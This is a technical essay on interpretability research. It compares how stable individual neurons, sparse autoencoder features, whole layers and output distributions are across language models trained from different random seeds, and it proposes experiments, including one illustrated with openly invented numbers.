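A neuron can have a large effect on next-token loss without being used in several distinct tasks. Suppose removing one neuron raises the loss by 0.5 on the 5 per cent of tokens that follow a comma, which raises the average loss by 0.025. Removing a second neuron also raises the loss by 0.5, but only on 0.1 per cent of tokens, spread over six different tasks, so the average rises by 0.0005. The first neuron has 50 times the effect on average loss, even though the second is used in more tasks.

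### Testing tasks and seeds together

A literature search found no study that ranks neurons for several tasks in several models trained from different seeds. Han and colleagues come closest in studying several tasks, but their six models are not retrained copies of one another, and they did not match neurons between them. Ablating one task's neurons affected the other tasks similarly across the models, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.59, but entirely different neurons in each model could produce the same pattern.

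In these results, only the neurons for language tasks appeared in the early layers, while those for all three kinds of reasoning were in the middle and late layers. Single-token and position neurons, which are common in GPT-2's early layers, may therefore contribute little to reuse between kinds of reasoning by this measure. However, the ranking used only the last token of each prompt, so it could miss what early layers compute at earlier tokens.

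The closest work on random seeds is *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025). They studied how models work out the meaning of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and repeated their training analysis for every random seed of Pythia-14M. But they studied attention heads rather than neurons, and only one task.

A joint study could use five GPT2-small models and six tasks that models this small can do: subject–verb agreement, the number of a pronoun, verb tense, "a" or "an", the right closing bracket, and repeating a name. In each model, the study would use attribution patching to rank the neurons for each task, and count the top 1 per cent (369 neurons) as serving that task. It would match neurons between models by their correlations on a separate collection of ordinary text, so that the tasks could not create the matches.

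The table uses invented numbers to show what the results for one of the five models might look like. A match means an excess correlation above 0.5. The last two columns give the number of neurons expected to serve three or more tasks if matching were unrelated to tasks.

| Other models with a match | Neurons | Serve 1 task | Serve 2 | Serve 3 or more | Expected, free shuffle | Expected, shuffle within groups |
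|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,500 | 240 | 60 | 30 | 3.3 | 18 |
| 1 to 3 | 2,500 | 200 | 30 | 10 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 0 | 32,864 | 1,075 | 130 | 40 | 71.3 | 52 |

Of the 1,500 neurons that recur in every model, 30 serve three or more tasks. If the number of matches per neuron were shuffled freely among all neurons, the expected count would be 3.3, so the recurring neurons seem about nine times as likely to serve three or more tasks as they would be by chance.

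This comparison overstates the excess because recurring neurons differ from the rest in other ways. Large output weights increase a neuron's estimated influence in every task. A neuron that is off in both prompts of a pair usually scores close to zero, so activation frequency also affects the estimate. The second shuffle therefore exchanges matches only between neurons in the same layer with similar weight norms and activation frequencies. It gives an expected count of 18, which removes more than half of the apparent excess. The remaining difference, 30 against 18, would be about three standard deviations.

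Both comparisons are worth reporting, because the stricter one, which controls for weight size, could hide a real effect. If a neuron has large weights because many tasks use it, this control removes part of what the study is trying to measure. Near-duplicate neurons also need to be grouped first, so that copies of one neuron do not count as separate cases of reuse.

A neuron's counterparts in other models should also serve the same tasks. For example, if a plural neuron in one model ranks high for both agreement and pronouns, its counterpart in another should too. Researchers could then check whether plural nouns activate these neurons in each task, and change the neurons' activations in all five models to see whether the models' choices shift in both tasks.

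The experiment would take little compute, since with 1,000 pairs of prompts per task, the rankings would need 90,000 passes through small models. GPT-2 small is too weak for most reasoning tasks, so testing those would require more capable models retrained from several seeds, which are harder to get than the compute.

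## Whether directions, features or groups are more stable than neurons

The matching methods so far test whether individual neurons recur. But a retrained model could hold the same information in different neurons, so hardly any would match even though little of importance had changed. Other units may survive retraining better, such as whole layers, directions that a second network finds, groups of neurons, or the model's output. However, we learn less about any particular part of the model when a broader unit recurs.

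### Whole layers

Some similarity measures compare two layers without asking which neuron matches which. Suppose two models read the same tokens, and the matrices $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ hold their activations, with one row per token and one column per neuron, each column shifted to a mean of zero. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{Y}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X}\rVert_F\,\lVert \mathbf{Y}^{\top}\mathbf{Y}\rVert_F}$$

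where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator reflects the covariance of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other. Rotating $\mathbf{Y}$ spreads these covariances differently over the neurons but leaves the sum of their squares unchanged. If one layer of 768 independent, equally variable neurons were a random rotation of another, their CKA would be exactly 1, yet a neuron's best match would have a correlation of only about 0.12.

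Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead finds a weighted sum of each layer's neurons such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Rotating or stretching either layer's activation space doesn't change the result.

*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) applied both measures to versions of ELMo, BERT, GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet, and searched for the best match for each representation neuron. Layers of the same model had similar individual neurons, as expected in a transformer, where each layer adds to the same residual stream. Models with different architectures had very different neurons, but their layers were considerably similar when measured with CKA.

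Wu and colleagues also tried to predict each neuron from all the neurons in another model's layer. This gave the highest similarity between models, which suggests that information in one neuron of one model is often spread over many neurons of another. But a prediction from hundreds of neurons can fit by chance much more easily than a match with a single neuron, so the two scores need separate chance levels.

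CKA can also overstate similarity because it gives most weight to the neurons that vary most. Suppose two layers of 768 neurons share only one neuron, whose standard deviation is 20 times that of the others. Their CKA would be about 0.995, even though the other 767 neurons had nothing in common. CCA is less affected because it rescales each direction. Wu and colleagues' CCA scores also showed similarity between models, but less of it, so high-variance neurons probably don't explain the whole result.

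Architecture also explains some of the similarity, since even untrained models were more similar within a family than between families. Wu and colleagues compared different architectures, so their study does not isolate the effect of a new seed. They cite a 2019 study by Voita and colleagues in which changing the training objective altered representations more than changing the random starting weights did. Layers of models that differ only in seed should therefore be at least as similar as layers of models trained with different objectives.

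### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A layer that recurs as a whole doesn't give us a catalogue of parts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to provide one by looking for meaningful directions instead of accepting the neurons' axes. It is a small network that researchers train to reconstruct a model's activation vector $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

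Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. $z_i$ measures how active feature $i$ is. Training minimises the reconstruction error while holding most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ at zero, either through a penalty or, in a TopK SAE, by keeping only the $k$ largest. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the model has coordinates, so features that share neurons can each have their own direction.

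An SAE starts from its own random weights, so two experiments are easy to confuse. Retraining an SAE on the same language model tests whether its dictionary is reproducible, while comparing SAEs trained on two separately trained language models tests whether the models have the same features. Only the second experiment resembles the search for universal neurons, because a language model's neurons don't change when only the SAE is retrained.

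Two SAEs for the same layer of the same model describe directions in the same coordinates, so we can compare those directions by cosine similarity. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. In a space of 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with it, so chance matches are very unlikely.

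### Retraining the SAE on one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features of each pair one-to-one to maximise average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of features were shared for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger.

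Later studies found higher match rates, mostly with smaller dictionaries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reported matches for 54.5 to 91.8 per cent of features for Google's text-embedding model gemini-embedding-2. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75 per cent of the time on average. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used only 15 features to classify the sentences a reasoning model writes. Over five seeds, 14 of the 15 features (93.3 per cent) matched.

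| Study | Activations | Dictionary size | Features matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Sentence averages, seven-billion-parameter reasoning model | 15 | 93.3 |
| Peng and colleagues | Text embeddings | 512 | 91.8 |
| Peng and colleagues | Text embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Residual stream, GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75 |
| Peng and colleagues | Text embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5 |
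| Paulo and Belrose | MLP, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42 |
| Paulo and Belrose | MLP, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30 |

The share of matched features falls steadily as the dictionary grows. The rows also differ in other ways, so dictionary size does not explain every gap. At 32,768 features, for example, Peng and colleagues' figure is 12.5 points above Paulo and Belrose's. But Peng and colleagues used a looser criterion, matching only decoder directions, and studied a model that gives each text a single vector instead of one per token, so their higher figure does not show that SAEs have become more stable since 2025.

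Within a single model, Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap decreased with larger dictionaries and when more features could be active at once, but increased with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Measured stability therefore depends on the SAE's design and training as well as on the language model.

The number of matched features rises with dictionary size even though their share falls. The percentages from Peng and colleagues correspond to 470, 3,564 and 17,856 matched features, so a dictionary 64 times as large had 38 times as many matches. To explain this, they propose that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that a small dictionary recovers the most common of these while larger ones add rarer features. As this theory predicts, 72.6 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match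 in every larger dictionary they trained.

Peng and colleagues' theorem guarantees much less recovery than they observed. If the frequencies of atomic features follow a power law with exponent 1.5, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the cube root of the dictionary size. For a dictionary of 32,768 features, that is 32 times an unknown constant. The researchers found much better recovery in simulations and doubt that the bound is tight. The experiments support a stable core of common features but don't show that the unmatched features would become stable in a large enough dictionary.

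### Why the other features change

A feature can be interpretable even if it has no match in another SAE. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the feature was active, but the feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Even with nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in each one had no match in any of the others. A single SAE therefore misses many interpretable features.

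Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Because stable features were active about 2.4 times as often, the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

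Stable and unstable features also differed in content. Automatic descriptions mentioned a substring for 38.9 per cent of unstable features and 11.3 per cent of stable ones, and used the word "phrase" for 4.1 per cent of unstable features and 32.0 per cent of stable ones. As with universal neurons, the features that recur seem to contribute more to the model's computation, though these results come mainly from one layer of one small model.

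Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs often divide the same region of activation space in different ways. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and another covers it with the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. Either set can represent every point in the plane with at most two active features. But the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.5, so none of the features match.

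Two findings support this explanation. The unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and a classifier trained to recognise them in one SAE worked almost as well in another. But the unstable features still filled roughly 60 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random direction would have about 60 per cent of its squared length in that subspace, so even unrelated sets of features would overlap considerably. The classifier is better evidence because it shows that unstable features lie in recognisably similar places in different SAEs.

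If the problem is the choice of directions, combining runs should help. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. Researchers who study reuse with SAE features could do the same, or at least report how often each feature reappears.

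### Comparing SAEs from different models

Cosine similarity cannot match features between separately trained models, because their coordinates need not correspond. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead ran both models on the same text and paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated best with its own. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. About 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs usually remained.

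They then tested whether the remaining features had a similar arrangement in the two models, using a version of CCA that first drops low-variance directions. For the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the features at random. So a linear transformation can approximately convert one model's feature directions into the other's. But the distances between features agreed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.195.

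The score of 0.70 covers only pairs that passed the filters, so it describes how the best-matched features are arranged, not what share of all features recur. The pairing was also noisy for rare features. Lan and colleagues used 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models, and a feature active on one token in a thousand would appear only about 22 times in that sample.

Peng and colleagues later counted matching features between gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b using about 89 million texts. Each model had a dictionary of 131,072 features. About 11,000 features (8 per cent) had a one-to-one partner in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21 per cent) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. Matched features included those for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code.

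These shares are higher than the 1 to 5 per cent of neurons that recur in GPT-2 and Pythia, even though the two embedding models differ in much more than their seeds. The comparison is not fair, however, because Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline and averaged over four models, and Peng and colleagues did neither. Embedding models also have to represent the meaning of a whole text, which may push them towards the same topics.

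A fair test would use two language models that differ only in their pre-training seed. Researchers would train two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on model A and one on model B, then match all the features by their activations on the same text. If 60 per cent of features matched between A's two SAEs and 45 per cent matched between A and B, retraining the SAE alone would account for 40 points of the mismatch, and changing the language model for a further 15. Without the second SAE on model A, researchers would attribute all 55 points to the change of language model. Matching the two models' neurons by the same criterion would show whether features are more stable than neurons.

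### Groups of neurons and outputs

Two models can divide up tasks in the same way even if no neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. The similar patterns of task overlap that Han and colleagues found in six models are therefore evidence about groups of neurons, not individual ones.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from a tiny attention-only model trained with four random seeds. The researchers estimated how strongly each of the model's 16 attention heads promoted or suppressed particular next tokens, then plotted tokens with similar profiles close together. The same kinds of token, such as numbers and word endings, tended to appear in the same parts of the plot in all four seeds. This is only weak support for stable groups of neurons, because the model had no MLP neurons and the comparison was largely visual.

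Output distributions are the broadest unit of comparison. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares five seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. It measures the KL divergence between two seeds' next-token probabilities, averaged over 4,662 positions in a text collection. Lower divergence means closer agreement.

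Agreement between the models rose and fell during training. For the first 16 steps or so, all the models gave every token nearly the same probability. Up to about step 256, they became more alike as they learned how common each token is. They then grew sharply apart until about step 2,000, when they were starting to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they started. Every model's predictions kept improving, even while the models were growing apart.

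The divergence between seeds before training is a misleading baseline, however. Untrained models agree because they have learned nothing, so trained models can diverge more and still share much of what they know. Comparing kinds of words is more informative. Seeds agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and prepositions, and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they diverged more at the end of training than at the start.

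This pattern may help to explain why many universal neurons respond to common tokens, punctuation or syntax, where models have plenty of examples to learn from. If two seeds make different predictions about a rare technical term, at least some of their computation must differ. But two seeds can also make the same predictions using different neurons, as the small XOR networks in the first section showed.

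### What neurons still offer

Neurons are part of the model itself, so everyone who downloads GPT-2 gets the same 36,864 MLP neurons. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) come from a second network and depend on its seed, size, sparsity and training data. The number of SAE features that two tasks share would therefore depend on these choices too.

Neurons are also exact parts of the computation. An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions and the offset, so a researcher can remove one neuron without approximating the rest. An SAE reconstructs activations with some error, and that error may contain information the language model uses. If a researcher replaces the activations with the reconstruction and removes one feature, some of the change in the output may therefore come from the replacement. The researcher can correct for this by adding the error back or by comparing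 with a reconstruction that keeps the feature.

A polysemantic neuron is still hard to interpret even if we can remove it precisely, and most neurons have no close match in a retrained model. The best argument for studying neurons is that a few do recur and respond to something recognisable. For the rest, SAE features may give a clearer description, provided they reappear when the SAE is retrained.

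### Choosing a unit for a claim

| Claim | Suitable unit | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two models represent text in a similar way | Whole layer | CKA and CCA, compared with untrained models of the same architecture |
| A model represents a particular concept | SAE feature | The feature reappears across SAE seeds, and its activations fit the concept |
| Retrained models represent the same concept | SAE features matched by activation | SAEs on models from several pre-training seeds, plus repeat SAEs on one model |
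| Tasks divide up a model in the same way each time | Groups of neurons | Task overlaps measured separately in each retrained model |
| A particular component affects several tasks | MLP neuron | Interventions in each task, with similar neurons as controls |
| Retrained models behave alike | Output distribution | KL divergence, reported separately for common and rare tokens |

To show that a general-purpose neuron recurs across models, researchers need evidence about that neuron in each model, not just similar layers or outputs. If a feature serves the same tasks in every model but is represented by a different combination of neurons in each, then the feature, rather than any single neuron, is general-purpose and stable.
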